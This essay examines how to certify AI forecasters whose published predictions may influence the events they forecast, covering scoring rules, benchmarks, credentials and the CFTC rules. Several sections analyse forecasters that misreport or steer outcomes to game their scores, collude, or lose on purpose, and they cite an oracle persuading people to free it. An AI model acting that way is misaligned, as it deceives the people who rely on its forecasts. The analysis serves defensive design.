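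The simplest safeguard is for the certifier to exempt any question on which an early warning might prevent serious harm, and to let the forecaster warn the responsible authority privately. The certifier must choose the exemptions before the lottery, without knowing which half a question would fall into. If it released alarming forecasts only after the lottery had sealed them, the two halves would no longer be comparable. An independent ethics board should approve the exemptions, as one approved Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment.

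Exempting warnings weakens the test, because they are the forecasts most likely to prevent the outcomes they predict. Without them, the test could find that publication has no effect even though the forecaster regularly helps to prevent the disasters it predicts. For some less urgent questions, the certifier could delay publication by a random number of days instead of withholding the forecast entirely. If people react within days, the outcomes may still reveal an effect, though a smaller one than withholding the forecasts would show.

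Withholding forecasts to measure their influence is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the forecaster is any better than the information people already have. Once a test has shown that the forecaster is skilled, that defense no longer holds, but this is also when its influence becomes worth measuring. A certifier should therefore run the withholding test on low-stakes questions before granting a credential and repeat it once the forecaster has a larger audience. By then, there will probably be fewer questions on which withholding a forecast is acceptable.

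## Questions and scoring rules that remove the reward for influence

A randomised publication test can reveal that a forecaster is influencing outcomes, but the forecaster may still get a better score for doing so. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove that reward, by scoring forecasts differently or by asking different questions.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worried that a superintelligent system that could only answer questions might choose its answers to persuade people to set it free. Their remedy also works for ordinary forecasters. With some small probability, software hides the system's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the system gets no reward, however accurate the answer was.

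A forecast can then earn points only when it cannot influence anyone. In those cases the event's probability doesn't depend on the forecast, so a proper scoring rule rewards the forecaster for reporting its true belief. But that belief is about what will happen if nobody reads the forecast, which can be very different from what happens when people do.

In the earlier epidemic example, the chance of an epidemic is 90 per cent without a warning and 0.9 − 0.6p after a published forecast of p. If the forecast will stay hidden, the forecaster's best report is 90 per cent. If the certifier publishes that number, people take precautions and the chance falls to 36 per cent. The forecast is then a poor prediction of what happens next, with an expected Brier score of 0.52. But it correctly gives the risk of doing nothing, which is what a ministry deciding whether to act wants to know.

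The method gives less useful answers when forecasts are self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only predictions that people could not read. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company on course to make 6 would therefore make 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because actual profits were then 30 per cent higher than predicted. The self-consistent prediction for that company was 10.5, but the training did not reward the network for predicting it.

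Hiding answers also leaves fewer forecasts to score. A certifier that hid 5 per cent of its forecasts would need to collect 10,000 to get 500 scores. However, a certifier that already seals half of its forecasts for a publication test could now score just the sealed half and use the published half only to measure influence.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one system's answer and then asking a second system the same question, because the first system could anticipate this and predict how people will react to the second system's answer. A certifier cannot prevent this when the public can consult other AI systems. The company may also attract paying customers when its published forecasts appear to come true. The certifier should therefore leave published forecasts out of its rankings.

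*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only inside the system's planning model. The system works out which answer would be most accurate in an imagined world where nobody reads it. People can still read every real answer, but a certifier would have to inspect the system's design to confirm that it works this way.

The choice of questions can also help. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone announces it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely. By this standard, a question about next month's rainfall is good, and one about which small company's shares will rise most is bad.

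### Paying for honesty instead of accuracy

Chan proposes giving the forecaster a fixed payment, minus a penalty if an audit finds that it misreported its belief. In the simplest version, the expected reward is

k − c(p − q)²,

where k is the payment, c sets the size of the penalty, p is the forecast and q is the event's probability before publication. The reward is highest when p = q. Making the event more predictable earns nothing, because the payment does not depend on the outcome.

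Adding an audit to the Brier score would reduce misreporting but not eliminate it. Suppose an event has a 60 per cent chance and the influence slope is 0.3. Under the Brier score alone, the forecaster's best report is 67.5 per cent. Adding a penalty equal to the squared misreport lowers the best report to 62.1 per cent, and a penalty ten times as large lowers it to 60.3. Chan proves that no penalty, however large, would bring it to exactly 60. A tiny misreport adds almost nothing to the audit penalty but still makes the event slightly more predictable.

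The audit would be hard to carry out. Chan gives the example of a financial institution that misreports a key figure, where investigators could demand its documents, but admits that it is unclear how to deter an algorithm in a similar way. A certifier could compare a company's published forecasts with its system's logs, which might catch staff who changed a number before publishing it, but not a system that had learned to produce the steering number directly. A certifier who already knew the true probability could catch such a system, but would not need its forecasts.

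The fixed payment also does not reward forecasters for knowing more than others. A certifier could adopt Chan's idea as a rule of conduct but could not use it to measure skill.

### Asking what would follow from each response

A forecast usually changes events because someone acts on it. Boeken and colleagues therefore ask for a separate probability of the outcome under each possible action. Climate scientists already do this when they project temperatures under different levels of air pollution.

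In the simplified Covid example, no single published number can be right, because an alarming forecast leads to social distancing that always works, and a reassuring one leads to no distancing and many cases. But a forecaster can correctly give two numbers, a 100 per cent chance of many cases without distancing and a zero per cent chance with it. Policy makers compare the two and choose distancing, so there are few cases and the forecast of zero gets a perfect Brier score. Publishing both numbers affects which response policy makers choose, but not what would follow from either.

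A conditional forecast works only if the condition covers every way the forecast can affect the outcome. For example, a forecast of many cases if the government does not order distancing may frighten people into staying at home anyway, which changes the chance of many cases. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how people react, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the condition blocks all such effects.

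In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about lunch at several restaurants but does not specify the dish. The forecaster can still influence what the professor orders. Describing the options in more detail leaves less room for influence but creates more options to forecast. Hudson shows that a decision maker can search a long list by repeatedly splitting it in half and comparing the halves, so about ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 options.

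### Why a conditional forecaster may still lie

Suppose a minister will choose whichever of two policies has the better forecast. The first has a 50 per cent chance of success and the second has a 25 per cent chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the minister picks the first policy and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first policy a 20 per cent chance and reports the second honestly, the minister picks the second and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false forecast is never tested because nobody tries the first policy, and the minister's chance of success is halved.

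A forecaster can even gain by lying about the option that people choose. Suppose a fund invests in a company only if its forecast chance of surviving with the money is at least 95 per cent. One company has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with the money and a 50 per cent chance without it. If the forecaster honestly reports 90 per cent, the company goes unfunded and the forecaster's expected score is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 95 per cent, the company gets the money and the expected score improves to 0.09, since lower scores are better.

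Boeken and colleagues prove that, for essentially any scoring rule that compares the forecast for the chosen option with the outcome, some way of acting on forecasts makes a wrong forecast score better than the correct one. This is true even if the condition covers every effect of the forecast. So no ordinary scoring rule works for every decision maker, but the forecaster may still have no reason to lie to a particular one.

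One solution is for the minister to award the forecaster one point if the chosen policy succeeds, plus a small multiple of an accuracy score. The multiple must be smaller than the difference between the policies' chances of success, here 0.25, so that greater accuracy can never make up for leading the minister to the worse policy. With a multiple of 0.2, and accuracy measured as 1 minus the Brier score, the honest forecaster's expected score is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 points, compared with 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41 for the liar.

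This could suit a minister who is hiring an adviser. It is a poor basis for a credential, because forecasters would score higher for advising on easier problems. Someone would also have to decide in advance what counts as success and estimate how far apart the policies are.

Their other solution removes the reward for predictability from the score. It keeps only the squared error, (p − q)², and drops the q(1 − q) term that steering reduces. Suppose a certifier has n outcomes with the same probability under the same condition, and a share m of them were Yes. It can then estimate (p − q)² by

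(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance differences between m and q. If the forecast was 70 per cent and 24 of 40 events happened, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.006 = 0.004. The formula needs at least two outcomes for each condition. With two, a correct forecast of 70 per cent would score 0.09 if both events happened, −0.21 if one did and 0.49 if neither did. These scores average to zero, as they should, but we could learn very little from a single score.

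This method needs large batches of cases, so it suits loans and hospital patients but not wars or elections. It also gives a perfect score, zero, to any forecast that brings about a matching outcome. In the earlier example of a newspaper forecasting bank runs, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent would both score zero on average, so the forecaster would have no reason to start a run or to avoid one. A forecaster that predicted the average default rate for every loan would also score zero, so the certifier would need another measure of skill.

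### Making forecasters compete for a fixed total

Hudson removes the reward for predictability by giving each forecaster a rival. With two forecasters and the Brier score, each one's score is its rival's penalty minus its own, so the two scores always add up to zero. If they report a and b, and the event's true probability is q, the first forecaster's expected score is

[(b − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(a − q)² + q(1 − q)]

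= (b − q)² − (a − q)².

The two q(1 − q) terms cancel. If both forecasters understated the merits of the minister's better policy, the minister would choose the more predictable one and both expected penalties would fall from 0.25 to 0.19. But each forecaster's score would stay at zero, because its rival's penalty would fall by the same amount.

A forecaster loses if it lies while the other is honest. In Hudson's main version, the minister believes the more favourable forecast for each policy. If one forecaster gives the first policy a 20 per cent chance and the other honestly gives it 50, the minister still chooses it. The liar's expected penalty is then 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar's expected score is −0.09. Hudson proves that when no forecaster can gain by changing its answer, the minister picks the best policy and every forecast for that policy is honest. Among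 rules that do not require specifying which outcomes are desirable, only those that make the forecasters' scores add up to a fixed total can achieve this.

The proof covers conditional forecasts. With ordinary published forecasts, a forecaster might still gain by pulling the outcome towards its own number and away from its rival's. Suppose the rival gives the self-consistent forecast, and the first forecaster has an influence slope of s and departs from that forecast by d. The first forecaster's expected score is (2s − 1)d², which is negative if s is below 0.5. With a slope of 0.6, a forecaster that published 100 per cent against a rival's 50 could raise the true probability to 80 per cent and gain 0.05. Joint scoring therefore removes the reward for moderate influence, but a forecaster with a very large following could still gain from its influence.

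Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks that predicted which of eight outcomes would follow from each of eight actions. A simulated decision maker used the predictions to choose an action, and the training accounted for how predictions affected that choice, so the networks could easily learn to steer the decision maker. The networks trained only for their own accuracy became the most accurate about the chosen actions. However, their accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving.

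Networks trained against a rival kept improving on both measures, even when the rival was an identical copy, because the training treated the copy's prediction as fixed. In a second experiment, Hudson used joint scoring to retrain a network that had already learned to steer outcomes. This reduced the steering faster and further when the rival was a slightly different version of the network than when it was an identical copy. The experiments used invented worlds, and Hudson calls for tests on real data.

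Near-identical forecasters are a bigger problem when scores serve as a credential. Two companies that built on the same model might give almost the same forecasts, and both would score about zero whether those forecasts were excellent or useless. Hudson's proof also assumes that forecasters have the same information. If one has more information than its rival about the second policy, it gains whenever the minister picks that policy, so it has a reason to give an overly pessimistic forecast for the first, at least if the minister averages the forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one.

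Two forecasters cannot collude to raise both their scores, because the total is fixed. They could still agree to steer an event for another reason, such as to win a bet, and score zero each. If they both gave the minister's better policy a 20 per cent chance, either could gain 0.09 points by breaking the agreement and forecasting honestly. That incentive disappears if one company owns both forecasters. The company could also have one of them lose on purpose. If that forecaster gave 0 per cent on every toss-up, an honest partner would gain 0.25 points per question. This is less useful in a larger field, because the bad forecasts raise every other entrant's score equally.

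Metaculus's head-to-head scores already work in much the same way, with human Pros as the rival. People are a sensible choice because they are less likely than another AI system to share a bot's mistakes. But the score depends heavily on the rival. In Wilson's summer results, the ten best bots nearly matched the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind. A bot level with the 274-bot team would therefore be a much weaker forecaster than one level with the Pros.

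### Untested branches and misleading conditions

No scoring rule can show what would have happened after a response that nobody chose. If a certifier asks 300 questions with two branches each, it gets 600 forecasts and can check at most 300. Prediction markets have to refund bets when a condition is not met, which Alexander gives as one reason they have been slow to offer conditional questions.

Boeken and colleagues discuss a method in which the decision maker sometimes chooses at random, so that every option has a chance of being tested. Outcomes of rarely chosen options count for more in the score. If an option is chosen 5 per cent of the time, its outcome gets 20 times the usual weight. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to trying an option they think is terrible. A score that multiplies one outcome by 20 is also very noisy.

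Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead readers about the effect of the condition. Alexander gives the example of a question about whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. Suppose a Republican is president and the economy has a 50 per cent chance of being bad before the election. The Democrats win 70 per cent of elections in a bad economy and 40 per cent in a good one. Whoever wins, a bad economy has an 80 per cent chance of staying bad and a good one has a 20 per cent chance of turning bad. The chance of a bad economy afterwards is then 58 per cent if the Democrats win and 40 per cent if they lose, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

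*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes the probability of an outcome when the condition happens to occur from its probability when someone deliberately brings the condition about. A minister usually needs the second probability, but real events mostly test forecasts of the first. A forecaster can narrow the difference by adding other circumstances to the condition, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten such yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which Alexander suggests an AI system could forecast at modest cost. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

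Some forecasting errors can be detected without knowing any outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a test that compares three forecasts: one for a condition, one for an event given that condition, and one for both together. If a forecaster gives distancing a 40 per cent chance, and an epidemic a 30 per cent chance given distancing, it must give both together a 12 per cent chance. If it gives 20 per cent instead, the forecasts are inconsistent, and a trader could guarantee a profit by betting against them. Passing the test is weak evidence of accuracy, because consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

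### How well AI systems answer conditional questions

AI companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch says in *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* that it forecasts both branches together to keep them coherent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a weekly dashboard, includes AI models' forecasts of how catastrophic risks would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected.

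There is much less evidence that such forecasts are accurate than there is for ordinary questions. According to Alexander, the institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The institute is working on a new benchmark, with results due in a few months.

The institute has tested models in simulated worlds, where researchers can save a game, change one thing and play both versions forward. In June, Lee and colleagues released a pilot in which nine models forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. Every model's forecasts were closer to the outcome, on average, when it knew that a civilisation had changed its government or received 500 gold. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, a meaningless condition hardly changed the Brier score, but the real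 change of government worsened it from 0.169 to 0.360. That is hard to reconcile with the average improvement, so the pilot mainly shows that models respond to a condition's content.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), the larger study that followed in November, tested 24 models. The researchers paused eight Freeciv games and played each one forward 1,000 times to estimate the true probabilities. The models made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened later, and forecast again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than 5 percentage points, models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But the revisions were often too large or too small, and on average the second forecasts were no more accurate than the first.

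No model beat a baseline that ignored the new fact and used average rates from other games. The baseline's mean squared distance from the true probability was 0.064, compared with 0.119 for the average model. This is weak evidence that the models have a specific problem with conditions, because no model beat the average rates on the main set of ordinary Freeciv questions either. Their failure to improve after learning the fact is stronger evidence.

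The models did better when they forecast a simulated epidemic after a vaccination campaign. All 23 that answered enough questions beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. The test was fairly easy, since the models were told in the question that the vaccine cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95 per cent. It was also small, with only 24 forecasts per model. The best systems could probably do better, because Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings where they could and gave the models only a summary of each world.

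A certifier could use simulated worlds as an entrance test for conditional questions, because in a simulation it can check every branch. Model rankings in the simulations agreed closely with rankings on Metaculus (a correlation of 0.90) but only weakly with those on ForecastBench (0.37), so the test could not replace a record on real events. A certifier also should not assume that a good record on ordinary questions extends to conditional ones.

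### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Can steering still pay? | What it requires | Main cost | Use in a credential today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only unread forecasts | No | Sealed forecasts that do not leak | Fewer scored questions, and less useful advice when forecasts are self-fulfilling | Yes |
| Fixed payment with an audit | No, if the audit works | A way to discover what the forecaster believed | No measure of skill | Only as a rule of conduct |
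| Conditional forecasts with an ordinary score | Yes, by changing which option people choose | A condition that covers every effect of the forecast | Most unchosen options stay untested | As a separate category, if the forecaster cannot affect the choice |
| Conditional forecasts with payment by results | No, if people choose the option with the best forecast | An agreed goal and a known minimum gap between options | Easier problems earn higher scores | No, but useful for hiring an adviser |
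| Brier score corrected for predictability | No | Batches of events with the same probability | No credit for telling cases apart | For repeated events, alongside a measure of skill |
| Joint scoring | Not for conditional forecasts, but possible for published ones with a slope above 0.5 | Independent rivals with similar information | The score depends on the rival | Yes, preferably against people and on sealed forecasts |

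## Writing a credential that separates skill from influence

A credential makes people more likely to act on an AI forecaster's predictions, so the forecaster's next score can change even if its developer doesn't change the system.

Suppose an unknown forecaster correctly gives each of many separate events an 80 per cent chance. Its expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. It then receives a credential, and newspapers start to print its forecasts, which can change the events' chances without changing the forecaster's skill. If the forecasts are self-fulfilling and raise each event's chance to 90 per cent, the expected score improves to (0.8 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. If they are warnings, and people respond in ways that cut each event's chance to 40 per cent, the expected score worsens to (0.8 − 0.4)² + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.40.

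The distortion from self-fulfilling forecasts can grow over time, because a better score makes the next credential more impressive and attracts more believers. When authorities heed a warning and prevent an epidemic, however, the forecaster looks wrong and loses its credential. The authorities then stop listening, and the next epidemic arrives as predicted, which makes the forecaster look accurate again.

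Nobody has measured this loop for a real AI forecaster. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives some reasons to expect it. An AI forecaster is a branded product that everyone can use and cite, and people may accept a figure like 11 per cent from a machine when it would sound falsely precise from a person. But the essay also contains a small piece of evidence against the loop. Its author asked two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his movement was spending heavily on, and did not give up hope when they put the chance at 1 and 2.2 per cent. If even enthusiasts discount unwelcome forecasts, a credential may add less influence than its publicity suggests.

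A record earned in obscurity therefore shows how well a forecaster predicts when few people are listening, and the certificate should say so.

### One record, two certificates

The table shows an invented record of 1,000 questions.

| Group | Questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed outcome, hard to influence | 780 | 0.105 |
| Undisputed outcome, open to influence, forecast published | 200 | 0.078 |
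| Disputed outcome | 20 | 0.12 as recorded, 0.45 if reversed |
| All questions | 1,000 | 0.100 as recorded, 0.107 if reversed |

The overall score is (780 × 0.105 + 200 × 0.078 + 20 × 0.12)/1,000, or about 0.100. Reversing all 20 disputed rulings raises it to about 0.107. The forecaster leaned towards the recorded answer on every disputed question, so the recorded score is also the best case. If it had leaned the other way on some of them, the certifier would have to find the best and worst rulings question by question.

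A careless certificate might read: "Over 1,000 questions, this forecaster had a Brier score of 0.100, which matches the best human forecasters." The score is correct, but the comparison isn't valid unless the humans answered the same questions. The certificate also omits that a fifth of the 1,000 questions were about events the forecaster might have affected.

The seller would probably like to advertise the score of 0.078. Influence could explain that score, but so could easier questions or luck. A perfectly calibrated forecaster expects to score 0.105 on questions whose likelier answer has an 88 per cent chance, and 0.078 if that chance is 91.5 per cent. With groups of these sizes, the gap of 0.027 between their scores is only about one and a half standard errors.

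The certifier can check whether the published questions were easier by scoring the market price in both groups, using the price from just before publication so that the forecast cannot have moved it. If the price scored 0.115 on the 780 questions and 0.088 on the 200 published ones, the forecaster beat it by 0.010 in each group, and the published questions were probably just easier. If the price scored 0.115 in both groups, the forecaster's lead on the published questions would be 0.037, and a publication test would be worth considering. This check is imperfect because subtracting the market's score makes forecasters look better on hard questions. Dominus found that when ForecastBench's market questions get harder, the average forecaster's Brier score rises only about two thirds as much as the market's.

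If the certifier found the 0.115 and the 0.088, a careful certificate could read:

> Version 3.1 of this forecaster answered 1,000 questions between January and June 2027. On 780 questions that its forecasts could hardly have affected, it had a Brier score of 0.105, against 0.115 for the market price. On 200 questions that its published forecasts might have affected, it scored 0.078, against 0.088 for the market price. The lower scores in this group probably reflect easier questions. The outcomes of the other 20 questions are in dispute, so the overall score lies between 0.100 and 0.107. About 4,000 people saw a typical forecast before its question closed. The developer and its staff held no bets on these events. This certificate does not cover forecasts with a much larger audience, and it expires on 30 June 2028.

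### What readers need beside the score

Readers also need to know whether the forecaster saw a market price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that GPT-4.5 returned the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus compared 30 pairs of runs in which ForecastBench's own baseline models answered the same market questions with and without the price. The median index rose from 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50 per cent, to 68.1 with it. In August, a forecaster that submitted the price it was shown would have scored 70.9, and three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better. A certificate should therefore print the score for copying the price next to the forecaster's own.

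The credential should date both figures. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The index depends partly on the average difficulty of the benchmark's questions, and that difficulty had risen.

Audience size is harder to summarise, because one finance minister may affect an outcome more than 100,000 casual readers. The certificate should therefore list public readers, paying clients and press coverage separately, and name any client with power over the events. Benchmark entries also become public before the outcomes are known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the benchmark publishes each set of forecasts after one day but starts to resolve them only after 14. Hardly anyone will act on an unknown company's forecasts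 in that time, but traders might act on those of a certified forecaster.

The certificate should state who resolved each group of questions, how many rulings an AI judge made, and how many errors a human check found. It should also state what would lead the certifier to reexamine the certification.

| What happens | What the certifier does |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the model or the research procedure | Tests the new version on new questions |
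| The audience grows tenfold, or a client gains power over the events | Repeats the publication test |
| A platform corrects a ruling | Recalculates the score and publishes the change |
| A resolution source proves unreliable | Moves the affected questions to the disputed group |
| An undeclared bet comes to light | Suspends the credential and investigates |
| Twelve months pass | Lets the credential expire |

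The tenfold threshold is a guess, because nobody knows how quickly influence grows with an audience. A certifier should still fix a number in advance, so it does not have to negotiate with a paying customer about when a forecaster has become famous.

### Developers who bet on the questions that grade them

Some developers of AI forecasters also trade. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, reported beating the stock market by 25 per cent, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

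Profits like these are good evidence of some kind of skill, since a trader loses money on every mistake. But a trader chooses which questions to answer, and an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for the few that are mispriced. Some of the profit may also come from predicting how a referee will read the rules. A buyer who wants forecasts on assigned questions therefore still needs the score.

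Trading gives the developer a reason to publish a false forecast. Suppose it believes an event has a 40 per cent chance, buys 100,000 contracts at 40 cents, and then publishes a forecast of 60 per cent. If trusting readers push the price to 50 cents, the developer can sell for a profit of $10,000 whether or not the event happens. The exaggeration adds an expected 0.04 to its Brier penalty on that question, or 0.00004 to its average over 1,000 questions, which no buyer would notice.

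A developer could also manipulate the market price that its forecaster is compared with. ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment uses the price on the day forecasts are due. If an event has an 85 per cent chance and the price is 80 cents, an honest forecaster expects to beat the market's Brier score by only 0.0025. If the developer first sold enough contracts to push the price down to 60 cents, the forecaster would expect to beat it by 0.0625. There is no sign that any entrant has done this, but it would be cheap in a thinly traded market. A certifier can make this manipulation more expensive by using an average price over several days.

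US law probably does not stop a developer from buying before it publishes an honest forecast. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. But JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* notes that the CFTC has traditionally let people trade on nonpublic information they obtained lawfully, and a company's own forecast seems to qualify. Publishing a forecast the company did not believe in order to move the price could be fraud under the same rule.

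The certifier therefore needs its own rule. The simplest would bar the company, its staff and any fund it advises from trading on a test question, or on a closely related contract, until the question resolves. That would cost a trading firm very little, because a test of 1,000 questions covers only a tiny share of the markets the firm could trade. If a firm already holds a position when a question opens, the certifier can exclude the question from that firm's test.

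Checking compliance should become easier on regulated exchanges. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities and that the new reporting system will start on 29 January 2027. A certifier has no right to see those data, but it can require the developer to hand over its account statements, and the exchange's records would make it riskier for the developer to lie. On an offshore platform that does not check identities, the certifier would have to rely largely on the developer's word.

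### Giving credit for a warning that worked

Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that climate scientists' worst forecasts will probably not come true, largely because those forecasts persuaded people to invest in green technology and regulate emissions. Forecasts that allowed for this response might have weakened it. The essay's remedy is to publish conditional forecasts.

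Scoring conditional forecasts as unconditional ones can change a forecaster's score a lot. Suppose a forecaster issues ten epidemic warnings, each giving an 80 per cent chance of an epidemic without a vaccination campaign and a 10 per cent chance with one. Health ministries run campaigns after six of the warnings, and no epidemic follows. They ignore the other four, and three epidemics occur. If the certifier scores all ten as plain forecasts of 80 per cent, the Brier score is 0.46, much worse than always saying 50 per cent. If it scores the probability given for the condition that held in each case, the Brier score is 0.082.

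The certifier has to insist on both numbers before anyone responds to the forecast. Otherwise, a forecaster that constantly predicts disaster could claim that each false alarm had saved lives. The forecast should also name the response, the body that would carry it out and the latest date by which it would have to happen to count. If the ministry does nothing and no epidemic comes, the warning counts as a miss.

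Even then, the 0.082 is an imperfect measure of skill. Ministries probably ignore the warnings they find least convincing, so the four ignored warnings may not represent all ten. Nobody can check whether the other six epidemics would have happened without vaccines. The certificate should therefore report the conditional record separately and describe the six as warnings followed by action, not as epidemics prevented.

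### What benchmarks and US regulators require now

Benchmark operators already have rules against ordinary cheating. ForecastBench gives entrants 24 hours to answer 500 questions and waits 50 days before ranking them. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* barred people from intervening in a bot's forecasts, allowed each user one prize-eligible bot, and required every bot to explain its reasoning. Bot makers also had to be willing to share their code or describe how the bot worked. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus annulled 30 of the tournament's 327 questions, or 9 per cent.

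Metaculus's general competition rules cover less of what a credential needs. Metaculus decides every resolution at its sole discretion and bars its employees, its partners' employees and their households from entering. But the rules don't restrict betting on the same events or address how many people saw a forecast. If Metaculus corrects a resolution after announcing the winners, it normally leaves the placings alone. That is reasonable for prize money, but a credential that people will rely on for another year should be updated when a resolution is corrected.

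US derivatives law deals with manipulation more directly, by allowing exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In a March 2026 advisory, summarised by the law firm Akin, CFTC staff warned that the risk may be higher when one person or a small group decides the result, as with a referee's calls. Staff also expect exchanges to monitor trading in real time and investigate anomalies.

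The duty continues after listing. The CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement* describes the evidence an exchange should be able to produce "on an initial and continuing basis". For cash-settled contracts, the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Additional requirements for cash-settled contracts* requires the exchange to keep checking the index that determines the payout and the method behind it. If there is a threat of manipulation, the exchange must try in good faith to fix the problem, amending the contract if necessary. A certifier could adopt the continuing checks but should not amend its questions, because a forecaster has to be scored on the question it answered.

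Contracts on war, terrorism, assassination, gaming and illegal acts face a further test. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reports that the CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December, which takes effect 60 days after official publication. Under the rule, the CFTC will first decide whether an event in one of those categories determines the payout, and then whether the contract is against the public interest. The June proposal in the Federal Register (2026) listed what the regulator would consider, including whether the settlement criteria are clear, objective and publicly verifiable, and whether the exchange can handle disputes.

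The proposal has a useful example for anyone who writes forecasting questions. An assassin could settle a seemingly harmless contract on whether Nicolás Maduro will be out of office by some date. The CFTC would treat it as an assassination contract unless its terms counted only exits such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death. The proposal also objects to contracts on which only insiders have any insight, such as where an army will attack, and a track record made of such questions would measure access to secrets.

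These rules apply to exchanges, so a forecaster or certifier can ignore them without breaking the law. They also concern deliberate manipulation, so a bank-failure contract could satisfy all of them and still be a bad test of a famous forecaster, whose honest forecast might start a run on the bank.

### Gaming the groups, and whether the effort is worthwhile

Dividing a record into groups lets the seller argue about which group a question belongs in. Moving ten confident misses, each with a penalty of 0.81, from the main group to the disputed one would improve the main score from 0.105 to 0.096. The seller might not need to persuade the certifier to move them. If the certifier counted every question that went to a formal dispute as disputed, the seller could challenge the rulings itself, typically for $750 each on Polymarket.

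So before anyone forecasts, reviewers should sort questions by how easily a forecast could influence the outcome. The type of source is a poor guide. Epoch AI puts economic statistics and share prices in the same half of ForecastBench, yet a trusted forecast can move a share price within minutes and cannot change last month's inflation. Reviewers should ask who would have to act differently to change the outcome, and whether those people would see the forecast. Disputes over the answer can arise only after this sorting, but people who have not seen the forecasts can decide whether the evidence supports more than one answer. Printing the overall range as well limits what a seller can gain by moving a miss to another category, because the miss still counts in the total.

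The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. In the invented record, the score on the careless certificate is 0.100 and the main score on the careful one is 0.105. The standard error of a score based on 1,000 questions is about 0.008, so luck affects the score more than the choice of certificate does. On ForecastBench's index, the difference between the certificates is 0.8 points, about an eighth of the gap between ordinary people and superforecasters.

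But influence, unlike luck, does not average out over more questions. Suppose that after certification the forecaster publishes more widely, so that its next 1,000 questions include 600 in the published group instead of 200. If its score in each group stays the same, its overall score improves from 0.100 to 0.089, and a certifier that looked only at the total would report progress. Sorting the questions would have prevented this mistake. If two reviewers each spent two minutes on every question, 1,000 questions would take them about 67 hours in total, and disclosing bets and readership would take less. These steps are enough for an unknown forecaster. The publication test takes far more work, so the certifier can save it for forecasters with a large audience or powerful clients.

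### Prediction as a form of control

Carissa Véliz remarks that the only sure way to know where people will be is to put them there. Her objection goes beyond scoring, because she treats accurate prediction by the powerful as a form of control. Harford shares some of this unease because some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that make the forecasts.

Taken literally, the remark applies only to certainty. Astronomers predict eclipses without causing them, and a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.105 is far from certain about most things. But Véliz is right about forecasters that can decide the outcome, since they can earn a perfect score with no skill. Google DeepMind and xAI both enter ForecastBench, and if a question were about whether one of them would release a new model by June, that company would be forecasting its own decision. A certifier should exclude every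 question that the developer, its owner or a major client could settle by choice.

Control can also hide a forecaster's errors. If a bank refuses loans to everyone its forecaster expects to default, it never learns which of them would have repaid. A credential could make this worse by giving the bank an official-looking reason for each refusal. The credential should include a warning that a record of predicting public events is no evidence of skill at predicting what individuals will do, although a bank may overlook it.

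Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, suggests that if one method of reasoning predicts best on a benchmark, people could certify it for contested questions too. AI systems could then hold opinions that did not simply reflect their makers' politics. Under the essay's proposal, an AI would describe life under each candidate and leave the choice to the voter. But a credential based on questions that resolve within months does not support even those descriptions, because nobody has scored the forecaster on what a presidency does to a country.

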